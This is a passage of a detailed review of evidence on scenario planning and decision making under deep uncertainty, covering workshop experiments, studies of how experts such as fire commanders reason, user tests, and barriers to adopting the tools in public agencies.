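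The changes tended to follow the story that each expert had been given. After one story, 288 of 404 judgements had changed. Overall, 47% of those changes favoured the investment and 53% went against it. The share in favour was 63% for investments that the expert's group had found useful in its story, and the share against was 69% for investments the group had found wasteful. The researchers had assigned the stories at random, so an expert's advice to the agency depended partly on which story they had been given. This is a good reason to use more than one story. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only about 37% of their judgements.

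In the third workshop, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 types of infrastructure, giving 351 answers before and 351 after. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. The share favouring a considerably more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) reports a related shift towards robust plans among people who used computed scenarios.

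This is the best evidence that workshops can move experienced people towards adaptive plans, but none of the workshops had a control group. A day of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect, and some answers would have changed if the experts had just filled in the questionnaire twice. The significance test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert supplied 13. The experiment could not show that the flexible strategies were better, either. Much American infrastructure was in poor condition, so some experts may have had good reason to want specific projects built at once.

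Phadnis and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that found opposite effects of scenarios on confidence. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less confident. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for fifty-year forecasts of quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who read scenarios were more confident than a control group.

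Differences between the tasks may explain much of this conflict. A story about world population gives a student who knows little about the subject something to rely on, while a story about a familiar market may make the student less sure of a forecast they already had. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the freight experts knew their field well and did not lose confidence on average. But they were rating their confidence in yes-or-no advice, and that confidence can stay the same while a person becomes less sure of a number. Schoemaker's experiment also had no control group, and Derbyshire and colleagues failed to reproduce its result in a similar experiment.

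### Experiments on bias and changing course

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. A council might approve a school that "keeps 200 of 600 families in the town" but reject the same school if told it "loses 400 of 600". Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did.

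Random assignment makes this a stronger test of cause and effect than the freight workshops. However, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just completed a long and careful process may rate their decision highly regardless of its quality. Derbyshire and colleagues add that neither the students nor the exercise was closely representative of real strategic planning.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a laboratory game in which a strategy that had worked stopped working, and players had to switch to a new one to succeed. Imagining several scenarios helped them switch, mainly by building their belief in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had done before. The study measured what players did, not how good they thought their decisions were. Players also saw how they were doing as they played, while a council planning a school would not find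 out for years.

### Experiments on forecasting

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that imagining scenarios could make experts' forecasts worse. According to Econlib (2006), the exercise led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. It most affected topic specialists who were "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, avoided the error because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

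Suppose an official gives the school a 30% chance of standing half empty and a 70% chance of filling up. The official then imagines in detail three ways it could end up half empty: a factory closes, builders go bankrupt, or births collapse. Each now seems to have a 20% chance of being the main cause, which adds up to 60%. The official still gives filling up 70%, so the total is 130%. On the website Edge, Tetlock described totals above 100% as a warning sign of incoherence. He still recommended imagining how past events could have gone differently, because it reminds people how little they knew at the time.

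A larger experiment, with Tetlock among the researchers, found a small benefit. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to 45 minutes of training in scenarios, training in probability, or no training, and also varied how much group members could see of each other's forecasts. The volunteers forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one.

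| First-year average score | First week, untrained | First week, scenarios | Middle two weeks, untrained | Middle two weeks, scenarios | Last week, untrained | Last week, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Working in teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

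Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. Over the year, scenario training improved accuracy by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with no training. Probability training improved accuracy more.

The result probably differs from Tetlock's earlier one because people were asked to do different things. Mellers and colleagues taught forecasters to think of more possibilities, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Those warnings address the error Tetlock had found. No group received scenario training without the warnings, so the experiment cannot show how much the warnings mattered.

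Neither result applies directly to the town. The tournament's questions stayed open for about three months on average, while a school lasts fifty years, and participants in a scenario workshop need not estimate probabilities. But after spending a day on a vivid story about an empty school, councillors may still pay too much to guard against one. They can reduce that risk by giving every story equal time and, if they later estimate probabilities, checking that they add up to 100%.

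### Why reviews do not settle the question

*Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (Oriol, Jorns and colleagues, 2024) aims to combine four systematic reviews of scenario planning that involves the people affected, and to standardise the method. The reviews were published between 2015 and 2021. A common procedure would make workshops easier to compare, but a review of reviews still depends on what the original studies measured. Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most of the literature explains how to run scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely shows which step produces which benefit.

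Better experiments are difficult to arrange. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that an organisation can hardly put half its executives through a scenario exercise and keep the rest from hearing about it. Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning whole organisations to use scenarios or not. If forty towns were planning schools, researchers could help twenty, chosen at random, to run workshops, and give the others the same time for ordinary discussion. Engineers who did not know which towns had used scenarios could then judge how well each plan would cope with futures that neither group had seen.

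## How experts reason, and where the tools depart from it

Lempert and colleagues defended robustness partly by arguing that many decision makers already seek it when they cannot predict. Naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real conditions, under time pressure and with incomplete information, offers a way to check this claim. In the 1980s, its researchers began interviewing people such as firefighters, naval officers and nurses about hard decisions at work. They found that experienced people seldom compare options. They usually recognise a situation, think of one action and imagine how it would go. DMDU tools work very differently, which may make them both hard for planners to use and useful.

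### How fire commanders decide

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers for the US Army. The officers had 23 years' experience on average, and each described a difficult incident, such as a factory fire or a rescue. The researchers marked every point in each account at which the officer could have done something else, which gave 156 decision points in 32 incidents.

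*Visualization of the Battlefield* (Ainslie, 1996) recounts that the researchers had expected the officers to narrow each choice to perhaps two options and compare them. Instead, according to a USDA Forest Service account, the officers said they never made decisions and simply followed procedures.

| How the officer chose | Week-long fire at an oil pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
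| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the usual action | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Invented a new action | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Recognition accounts for 127 of the 156 decisions, or 81%. The officers took less than a minute over about 78% of all the decisions.

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. A commander notices a few cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises the fire as one of a familiar type. The commander then knows what to aim for, what should happen next and which action usually works. If that action looks risky, the commander imagines carrying it out. The commander goes ahead if the action works in imagination, adjusts it if it nearly works, and turns to the next most usual action if it fails.

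In one case, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. The officer ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think the officer had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not match the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

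Another officer had to secure a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The officer considered a standard harness, imagined turning her over to fasten it, and rejected it as too dangerous. A standard strap had the same drawback, and the officer could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. The officer then thought of a ladder belt, which fastens from behind, and chose it less than a minute after arriving, without ever comparing two options. But ladder belts are made to fit sturdy firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman slipped through this one into the arms of a second crew below. The officer realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better. The imagined rescue had left out the fit of the belt, much as an analyst's model can leave out an important variable.

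These interviews are good evidence of how commanders believe they decide. The interviewers looked first for comparisons between options and tried other explanations only when they found none, so they probably did not steer officers towards the result. But the officers relied on memory, and four of the incidents were more than five years old. The researchers sometimes had to suggest the alternative action themselves before they could count a decision point. They studied how commanders decide, not how well, and found errors of judgement in some cases.

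Later studies found the same pattern in other work. Ainslie reports that naval officers made 95% of their decisions without comparing alternatives. Klein and others found in 1995 that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance, which helps explain how people can decide well without listing options.

The pumping-station fire is the case most like long-term planning. The local firefighters had never seen anything like it, and several departments had to coordinate without a clear commander. They eventually brought in consultants. Those involved compared options in 8 of 22 decisions (36%), nearly always as a group, against 10 of 134 in the other incidents. Klein and colleagues give the pumping-station share as 59% in their text, which does not match their own table. By either figure, experienced people compared options much more often when the problem was unfamiliar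 and they had time to discuss it.

### Making sense of a situation with a story

In sensemaking, people work out what is going on before they decide what to do, often by building a story that connects the facts. Ainslie describes an American cruiser escorting an unarmed ship through the Persian Gulf when two Iranian fighters began circling nearby. The fighters turned on the radar that pilots use to aim weapons, and the rules of engagement would have allowed the captain to fire. The captain tried to imagine an attack but could not see why pilots planning one would make themselves so conspicuous. A story in which they were only harassing the ships fitted everything they had done, so the captain prepared the cruiser's defences but did not shoot.

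A story can also fit the facts and be wrong. In 1988 another American cruiser, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacker.

People keep these stories simple. Klein and Crandall studied 102 descriptions of mental simulations, in which people imagine how a situation came about or how it will develop. According to Ainslie, the median simulation had three causal factors that varied and about six steps. Some people used as many as six factors, although a passage quoted on the reading site Bookmate gives a "maximum of three moving parts". A planner who imagines house building, births and mortgage rates all changing together has already reached the median of three factors, before considering buses or rival schools.

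### How officers cope with uncertainty

Fire commanders seldom have time to worry about what they don't know. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) looked at a wider range of decisions by asking 102 Israeli officers on a staff course to write about one they had made under uncertainty. The officers wrote before the course began, so the course could not influence their accounts, and nobody told them what "uncertainty" meant. Lipshitz and Strauss defined it as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action, and sorted 122 instances of it by the cause of the doubt and the officer's response.

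| Response | Too little information | Poor understanding of the situation | Options too evenly matched | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the doubt, for example by collecting facts or asking advice | 7 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| Prepare for bad outcomes | 8 | 13 | 7 | 28 |
| Fill the gap with an assumption | 12 | 13 | 2 | 27 |
| Weigh pros and cons | 4 | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Ignore the doubt, follow a hunch or gamble | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
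| Total | 36 | 54 | 32 | 122 |

The officers chose a response to suit the kind of uncertainty they faced. They were most likely to look for facts or advice when they didn't understand a situation, to make an assumption when information was missing, and to weigh pros and cons when two options looked equally good. Decision theory textbooks advise people to reduce uncertainty as far as they can, express the rest as probabilities, and put those into a formula, but none of the officers put a number on their uncertainty.

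DMDU methods fit these habits better than the textbook method does, because they do not start from agreed probabilities. They also rely heavily on preparing for bad outcomes, as officers did in almost a quarter of their responses. But in 26 of those 28 cases, the officer prepared for a specific danger. In only one did the officer avoid an irreversible action, although adaptive planning depends on avoiding such actions to keep options open.

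An officer who fills a gap with an assumption keeps it until new evidence contradicts it, whereas an analyst running a model changes the assumption on purpose to see whether the plan still works. For example, a school planner who assumes that builders will finish 60 houses a year may notice the mistake only when they finish 30, but an analyst would already have tested the plan with 30 houses a year.

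The officers wrote their accounts from memory and probably underreported ignoring a doubt, since that is embarrassing to admit. When an officer used several responses, Lipshitz and Strauss counted only the first. A later study of police, also called *Coping with uncertainty*, avoided relying on memory by testing the same set of responses on a team during a live simulated hostage negotiation. It added one more response, thinking critically about an action while carrying it out.

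### The two processes side by side

| Stage | An experienced person | An analyst using DMDU tools |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Notices a few cues and recognises a familiar type | Lists every factor that might matter and gives each a range |
| Testing a plan | Imagines one concrete case with about three changing factors | Runs a model in hundreds or thousands of futures |
| Choosing | Takes the first action that seems workable | Ranks plans by a rule, or finds the set of plans that no other plan beats |
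| Explaining the result | Tells a causal story | Reports statistics, such as coverage and density |
| Acting | Watches for anything that does not fit expectations | Sets signposts and triggers in advance |

Suppose a town planner who has opened several schools hears that show homes on the new estate are not selling. The planner remembers an earlier estate that took twice as long to fill as its builder had promised. From that one cue, the planner concludes that the school will be half empty at first and asks for temporary classrooms. An analyst would list births, mortgage rates and many other factors, most of which may not matter. The planner is faster and knows something about builders' promises that may not be in the model. But the planner will mostly think of problems that resemble old ones, while the analyst may find a combination of factors that the town has never seen.

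The planner and the analyst differ most when they test the plan. The planner imagines one housing estate being built slowly, in detail that includes the parents who give up and move their children elsewhere, but cannot tell from this case whether the plan would also fail if building were fast and births fell. The analyst runs 1,000 futures that include that combination, but nobody examines each run closely enough to notice something absurd, such as builders finishing an estate before the road to it opens.

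A fire commander and an RDM analyst may both say they want a plan that is good enough, but they mean different things. The commander considers one action after another until one works in a single imagined course of events, while the analyst tests a plan against one future after another until it fails. RDM's founders were therefore right that experienced people look for acceptable plans instead of the best one. But these studies do not show that experienced people test a plan against many futures, which is the part of robustness that needs a computer.

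Many-objective search departs further from unaided reasoning, because it gives planners hundreds of plans to choose from. Ainslie mentions Fredkin's paradox, which holds that the more alike two options are, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. Many of the plans may be nearly identical, so a planner who stops at the first acceptable one may lose little. But the loss could be large if the remaining plans include a different kind of solution, as water transfers were for the North Carolina utilities.

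Scenario discovery moves closer to human reasoning as it reduces many uncertain factors to a few that people can hold in mind. The renewable energy search began with nine factors and ended with a box that limits three, and the school's box limits two. But the school's box gives the council only two conditions and no sequence of events, while the workshop's story about the bankrupt builder gives causes and dates. A councillor can challenge any step of the story, perhaps by asking whether young couples would really rent elsewhere, but has to go back into the model to challenge the box. However, the box shows how many of the sampled failures it accounts for, which no single story can do.

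The tools resemble expert reasoning again once a plan is under way. The fire officer left the burning house because events did not match expectations, and a trigger works in a similar way. Adaptation pathways also resemble a mental simulation more than the other tools do, since they show a short series of steps with a cause for each change. This may be another reason planners like them.

### Tests with users

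Researchers have tested some computed results on the kinds of people who would use them. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) summarises workshops with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California. Water managers were used to uncertain population and economic forecasts, variable weather and El Niño, but lasting climate change was a new uncertainty for which past experience was a weaker guide. The workshops could reveal what managers found useful or confusing, but with no similar agency for comparison, they could not show whether the managers would have planned worse without the workshops.

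Parker and colleagues used experiments and interviews to evaluate the results of scenario discovery, including searches that use principal components, which combine several factors into one axis. In the town, house building and births might be combined into a single measure of growth. A combined axis can fit the failures more closely, but councillors then have to understand a quantity that nobody measures directly. Coverage and density don't show whether councillors understand it, so researchers have to test such scenarios on people.

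*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* measured how the presentation of uncertainty affected people's choices. Participants used a computer tool to explore many options and recommend a fishery management strategy that had to meet several objectives under great uncertainty. One version of the tool presented the uncertainty as a forecast with best-estimate probabilities, and the other presented it as a set of alternative scenarios. Participants who used the scenario version were significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty.

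Both groups explored the options in much the same way, although the researchers had thought scenarios might help people redesign their options. The difference between the groups seems to have come largely from the attention that scenario users paid to the worst futures. This makes the result harder to interpret, because attention to bad futures helps people who would otherwise overlook them, as a planner who imagines only one case may do, but it could also make people too cautious. If the probabilities in a forecast are sound, someone who concentrates on the worst case may give up a good catch in most years to avoid a very unlikely collapse. The experiment shows that the form of presentation can change a choice, but whether people think the choice got better will depend on their views about robustness.

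Lempert, who helped develop RDM, took part in all three studies. Their findings would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the method had also tested it. Some recent evaluations have examined the computed scenarios rather than the people who use them. *Simulation-Based Generation and Analysis of Multidimensional Future Scenarios with Time Series Clustering* (2024) notes that researchers have done little to evaluate scenarios after generating them, and proposes visual and statistical ways to do so. Ter Horst and colleagues likewise tested their search methods on drawn shapes. Such tests can help identify an algorithm that describes failures accurately, but a council may still misunderstand the description.

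### When to distrust intuition

Defenders of the tools can accept all of Klein's findings about fire commanders and still argue that planners should reason differently. In 2009 Klein wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, about when to trust expert intuition. They agreed that it should be trusted only if the situation is regular enough for cues to have a reliable meaning and the person has had a long time to learn those cues, with prompt and clear feedback.

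Firefighting often meets both conditions. Houses burn in similar ways, and experienced commanders have attended hundreds of fires. When a crew's water reaches the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. An officer in Klein's study saw no such change and soon suspected that the fire was somewhere else.

A school planner, by contrast, gets little clear feedback. One who opens a school every three years will have opened eight after 24 years, and the oldest will be less than halfway through its fifty-year life. If a school is half empty, the planner may never learn whether the cause was its size, the housing market or a rival school. Conditions may also change. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) quotes the slogan "Stationarity is dead", meaning that the past range of rainfall and river flow is no longer a safe guide to the future.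 A water manager with thirty years' experience may mistake the start of a permanently drier climate for an ordinary drought.

On this view, it would be a bad sign if a tool felt natural to planners. A tool that let them pick out the cues they already trust, imagine one likely future and accept the first workable plan would repeat the errors they make without it. Listing factors is tedious because the list includes things planners have learned to ignore, but it is useful when one of those turns out to matter. Planning a school or a reservoir also leaves time for analysis, so the usual objection that there is no time for it does not apply. Klein and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people trained in formal decision strategies performed better when they had enough time but showed no sign of a benefit when time was short.

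Ainslie's report generally favours naturalistic methods, but it recommends formal analysis when stakes are extremely high, conditions are complex, time is available and the people deciding have little relevant experience. One of its examples is deciding where to build an airport. Most of the decisions for which researchers developed DMDU methods meet these conditions.

This is a strong argument against relying on intuition alone, but it doesn't show that the tools are reliable. The analyst chooses the ranges, the model, the definition of failure and the box, and doesn't get prompt feedback on these choices either. An analyst who has modelled school enrolment for twenty years may have no more experience of how models perform over fifty years than the planner has of how schools do. But other people can at least inspect and change the analyst's judgements.

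Planners' intuition is better on some parts of a problem than on others. A planner who has commissioned eight schools has probably learned within a year or two, each time, whether the contractor met the deadline. That planner's estimate of how long six extra classrooms will take to build may be better than a figure from a manual. The same planner has no comparable experience of predicting births thirty years ahead. An analyst should therefore ask the planner for construction times but test a wide range of birth numbers.

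### What better design can and cannot remove

Planners find the tools awkward partly because of interface problems such as slow software, unfamiliar terms and crowded charts, which designers can fix without losing anything. The reasoning is also awkward, because planners may have to consider futures they think unlikely, state in advance what would count as failure, or watch a favourite plan fail. If designers remove these demands, they may also remove the reason for using the tool.

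An analyst can start by translating the box into a form people already use. The analyst could pick one failing future from inside the box and describe it year by year, including how many houses the builders finished and how many children enrolled. This would give councillors a concrete case to think through instead of a list of limits with a density of 64%. The analyst should add one or two futures from the same box in which the plan succeeds, as it does in 36% of them, and at least one failure from outside the box. Otherwise, the story could make one kind of failure seem more likely than anyone has reason to believe, as Tetlock found with detailed scenarios.

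To check whether a change affects only the interface, it helps to ask what the change leaves out. Replacing "coverage of 80%" with "this explains 160 of the 200 failures" doesn't change the result. Hiding all the futures that the planner thinks implausible also makes a chart easier to read, but it removes the ones that could have changed the planner's mind.

The fishery experiment shows that this distinction is hard to make in practice. Participants had similar tools and explored their options in similar ways, but presenting the uncertainty as scenarios changed their choices. A designer's choice of display partly determines which futures people notice. Designers could show both versions and tell users that the scenarios may draw attention to bad futures without showing how likely they are.

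Faster software might help planners develop intuition as well as make the tools more convenient. A planner who could change the school's design and see the result at once would get the repetition and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs. After a few hundred attempts, the planner might recognise a risky pattern immediately. But the planner would be learning how the model behaves. If the model was wrong about how fast builders can add classrooms, practice would make the planner more confident without improving their judgement of a real school.

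Kwakkel treats joint sensemaking as one of three main ideas behind DMDU, alongside exploratory modelling and adaptive planning. He too would show people the trade-offs before asking for weights. If they still can't agree on a plan, they can try weighting the objectives or framing the problem differently. A commenter on his article pointed out that people's values enter the analysis before anyone discusses trade-offs. Researchers who model when algae will spread across a lake have already decided that clear water matters, which is another reason to invite residents early.

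Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues more broadly for combining analysis with deliberation. He argues that predictions can undermine trust and lead to poor decisions when experts themselves are sure to be surprised. He recommends using several models, learning over time, and having experts and the people affected produce robust solutions together. In the town, councillors and parents would explain what they want from the school and what they think drives enrolment. Analysts would test the plans against those explanations, and the group would discuss the failures before asking for another round.

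This division of work uses the planner's intuition without making it the only test. A parent can explain why families leave, and a computer can check that explanation in 1,000 futures while keeping track of every factor. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed 37 infrastructure case studies and found that applications of the methods largely overlooked the individuals who make the decisions, including the experience and values they bring to a tool's results. It recommends that analysts study these people before choosing a method.

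Lempert says that DMDU can "repair the fractured conversations among policy experts, decisionmakers, and the public". The user tests do not establish this, because the fishery experiment measured choices between strategies, not trust among people in a dispute. Deliberation can also fail when a confident official dismisses an unwelcome future as unrealistic before anyone discusses it, and the rest of the group may be relieved to agree. The group can guard against this by keeping each future in the analysis unless someone who wants to drop it can explain which assumption is wrong.

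## How much the tools are used, and what holds organisations back

Nobody keeps a register of the plans that organisations make with DMDU tools. Researchers have instead counted published case studies, software packages and the scenarios in one region's planning documents. These counts all suggest limited use, but they measure different things and do not explain why planners hold back. The main evidence on planners' reasons comes from older research on planning software and from people who have tried to bring DMDU methods into public agencies.

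### Published case studies

Bonjean Stanton and Roelich found their 37 infrastructure cases through Google Scholar. They ran 26 searches, most of which combined "deep uncertainties" and "case study" with one of five methods and one type of infrastructure, such as water or transport. The searches returned 2,053 documents, including duplicates. They kept those that were in English, dated from 2010 to February 2020, and applied one of the methods to one of the types of infrastructure. This left 43 documents, some of which described the same case.

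Of the 37 cases, 28 (76%) concerned water, six transport and two energy, and one covered several utilities. About 80% only showed how a method could be applied, or were exploratory research. In the rest, about seven cases over ten years, an organisation had put the method into practice or researchers had worked for named decision makers.

Bonjean Stanton and Roelich did not check whether the demonstrations affected later decisions, so the 80% is not a failure rate. If a water company read a demonstration in 2014 and changed its plan in 2018, the case would still count as a demonstration. The sample also over-represents academic work, because an agency that tests its own plans has little reason to publish the results, and its report might not use the phrase "deep uncertainties". Limiting the search to English probably excluded some Dutch cases, and the Netherlands applies these methods more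 than most countries. But some of the seven or so practical cases may have had no effect, since a decision maker can commission an analysis and ignore it.

Of the 43 documents, 15 described people with a stake in the decision helping to shape the analysis, for example by choosing the measures of success. The others mentioned such people only in passing or used them as sources of information. None analysed their goals, values and assumptions. In the town, analysts might hold a workshop with parents without learning that half of them want a small school whatever happens to enrolment. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich accept that some researchers may have done this work but left it out because journals limit the length of articles. This is only a partial explanation, since 24 of the documents were theses, reports and other texts from outside peer-reviewed journals, and many texts of this kind have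 more room.

### Software and guidance

In *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) listed what is available to people who want to use the methods. They surveyed the more than 1,400 members of the DMDU Society's mailing list between March and May 2024. They received 33 entries and added 16 of their own. After removing entries that were irrelevant or not open to the public, they had 28 resources, such as handbooks and training games, and 16 software tools.

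Their list and the published cases differ in which methods are popular. A resource can cover several methods, so the right-hand column does not add up to 28.

| Method | Published cases (of 37) | Guidance resources (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Decision Making | 19 | 9 |
| Adaptation pathways | 15 | 19 |
| Decision scaling | Not included in the search | 5 |

Researchers may prefer to demonstrate RDM because it gives them a technical problem to publish on, while people writing for planners may choose a method a council can start without a model. But part of the difference may come from who made the list, since four of its six authors work at Deltares, the Dutch research institute that helped develop pathways, and the authors supplied about a third of the original entries. A second person reviewed every entry, which guards against misdescribing a resource but cannot correct for resources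 nobody submitted.

Only three of the 16 tools, EMA Workbench, Rhodium and openMORDM, cover every analytical step: generating plans, generating futures, measuring robustness and finding the conditions under which a plan fails. Even with these three, users may have to calculate the robustness scores themselves. Kwakkel, who co-wrote the list, also wrote EMA Workbench. People use most of the tools through a programming language, usually Python, but a few run in a web browser or have their own screens and menus. Schlumberger and colleagues judge that none requires advanced coding.

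Basic coding is still an obstacle for a town planner who has never written a program. Schlumberger and colleagues expect AI coding assistants to reduce it, and an assistant can now write the few dozen lines that a simple study needs. The planner would still have to choose the ranges, define failure and notice when a result makes no sense. Good instructions for these steps are scarce. Schlumberger and colleagues found plenty of general introductions, and think the field needs few new ones, but they found only about five resources with detailed technical guidance.

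The catalogue shows which tools exist but not how many people use them, because it counts each tool once whether it has two users or two thousand. Fewer than 3% of the mailing list replied, even if every entry came from a different person. Schlumberger and colleagues suggest that the lack of such a catalogue has slowed adoption, but they surveyed people already interested in the methods and did not ask planners who avoid them why.

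### Scenarios in California's Delta

Plans are a better guide to everyday practice than papers or software. The Delta Independent Science Board, a panel of scientists, advises California on the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, a low-lying area that carries fresh water to cities and farms across the state. Its members analysed 18 documents from 2016 to 2023 that contained scenarios for the area, and interviewed people who had written or might use them. Werner and Wainger (2026), in *Delta Independent Science Board Update*, report that most of the documents explored high uncertainty but none explored deep uncertainty.

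Five of the 18 documents included a worst-case scenario, and seven drew on the views of outsiders. Potential users told the board that the scenarios left out important things. According to the Delta Stewardship Council's *Delta Independent Science Board (Delta ISB) Update* (2026), the scenarios' developers did not use extreme or compounding effects. This is hard to reconcile with the five worst-case scenarios, unless the board thought they were too mild or dealt with only one danger at a time.

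The result depends on the board's definition of deep uncertainty, which emphasised catastrophic events that occur together, such as an earthquake during a drought. But *Understanding Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Wallace, Wainger and colleagues, 2024) reports that California's Department of Water Resources had already used decision scaling in 2019 to test how the State Water Project, which supplies almost 27 million people, would perform under many combinations of temperature and rainfall. Planners can therefore use a DMDU method and still fall short of the board's standard, so the figure of none in 18 is better evidence of how extreme the scenarios were than of which methods the planners used.

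The board also looked only at documents that contained scenarios, which excluded planners who relied on a single forecast. A review of every plan in the Delta would probably have found even less exploration of uncertainty. Other regions may differ, especially those where national guidance recommends pathways.

### Lessons from earlier planning software

Complicated software had disappointed planners long before DMDU tools existed. In the 1960s, American researchers built computer models of land use and transport for whole metropolitan areas. In 1973 the planning researcher Douglass Lee published a "requiem" for them, arguing that they had generally achieved none of their builders' goals, and that each goal could either be met more cheaply or be replaced by a more useful question. The models were meant to explain a whole city at once but were too coarse to help with a particular neighbourhood.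 They were also expensive, needed enormous amounts of data, and were so complicated that people could not tell why they gave a particular result. Bankes made much the same complaint about army simulations two decades later.

Later developers of planning support systems tried to avoid these faults. In 1999 Richard Klosterman described What if?, a map-based program that does not try to predict a city's future. The user scores each piece of land for how well it suits houses, shops or farms, then states how much land each use will need. The program assigns the most suitable land first. A town could, for example, give flood risk more weight and see the new houses move uphill on the map. This is a simple form of exploratory modelling, in which the user tries one set of assumptions at a time instead of searching thousands of runs for failures.

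Simpler software did not lead to wide use. In 2005 Guido Vonk, Stan Geertman and Paul Schot used an international survey to find out why. The main obstacles were that planners knew little about the systems, had little experience with them and little intention of trying them. In a 2008 book chapter, Geertman argued that a system's usefulness depends on whether it suits the planning task, the people involved and the way they plan, so developers should start from those needs instead of from what the technology can do. In 2014 Peter Pelzer and others reported that Dutch practitioners who used a digital map table, a large touchscreen that a group can stand around, valued it mainly for improving communication and collaboration.

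Researchers often cite this literature to explain why planners make little use of scenario tools in general. For example, *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) says that adoption has often suffered from "mismatches between system capabilities and how experts actually reason in practice". The paper makes this claim while discussing deep uncertainty, but the sources it cites are Klosterman's article, Geertman's chapter and the map-table study. Klosterman described a program and did not measure why people avoid such programs. Geertman's argument about fit comes closest to the claim, but it concerns planning tasks and settings more than the steps of an expert's reasoning. The map-table study reported what users liked. None of the three studied people using RDM, scenario discovery or pathways.

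The claim could still be true. If planners struggle with maps, which they use every day, they are unlikely to find a nine-dimensional box easier. The fire-commander studies also give independent reasons to expect these tools to fit poorly with unaided reasoning. But a planner who receives an analyst's report may never use the software, so awkward software matters less for RDM than for a map-based system that planners operate themselves.

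The 2005 survey also points to a simpler explanation than a conflict with expert reasoning, which is that some planners have never heard of the tools. Suppose 100 towns don't use scenario discovery. If 70 have never heard of it, 20 cannot afford it, and 10 tried it and found the results baffling, redesigning the output would help only the last 10. Nobody has published a breakdown like this for DMDU tools, so designers who concentrate on fitting them to expert reasoning may be working on a minor part of the problem.

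### Who reports the organisational obstacles

Bloemen, Hammer and colleagues (2019), in *DMDU into Practice*, warn that researchers often assume organisations will automatically welcome their methods. They draw on the Dutch Delta Programme, where organisational factors strongly influenced whether people used a method and whether it worked. Of the 37 infrastructure cases, only a handful described how the organisation worked, and most came from researchers outside the organisation.

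Accounts of the obstacles therefore come mainly from people who have promoted or used the methods. Wallace and colleagues summarise five seminars that the California board held between April 2023 and January 2024. The speakers included Lempert and Haasnoot, who helped develop the main methods, and Andrew Schwarz, who uses several of them at the Department of Water Resources. Kruitwagen's *Decision Making Under Risk & Uncertainty* reports the views of more than 60 people from industry, government and universities who met at Imperial College London in 2016.

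The people giving these accounts know the obstacles well, but the developers among them have a reason to blame organisations instead of their own tools. Nobody interviewed a sample of agencies that had considered a method and turned it down. The accounts are therefore better evidence that the obstacles exist than of how often each one is decisive.

### Rules that call for a single number

Suppose the town needs a grant, and the application form has room for one enrolment forecast and one benefit–cost ratio. The council forecasts that the school will fill. Its fourteen-classroom plan costs $14 million. The ten-classroom plan costs $11 million, plus $5 million if the town has to add four rooms later. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, ignores discounting, and assumes builders add the rooms on time.

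| Plan | Cost if school fills | Benefit | Ratio | Cost in a slump | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen classrooms | 14 | 21 | 1.50 | 14 | 12 | 0.86 |
| Ten classrooms, spare land | 16 | 21 | 1.31 | 11 | 12 | 1.09 |

The large school scores higher on the application form because the form leaves out the slump, in which the large school's costs would exceed its benefits. If the chance of a slump is above 40%, the smaller school has the higher expected net benefit. The council could discuss that threshold, but the form has no place to report it. An analyst might attach the slump figures as an appendix, but the grant officers would still rank the application by the ratio on the form.

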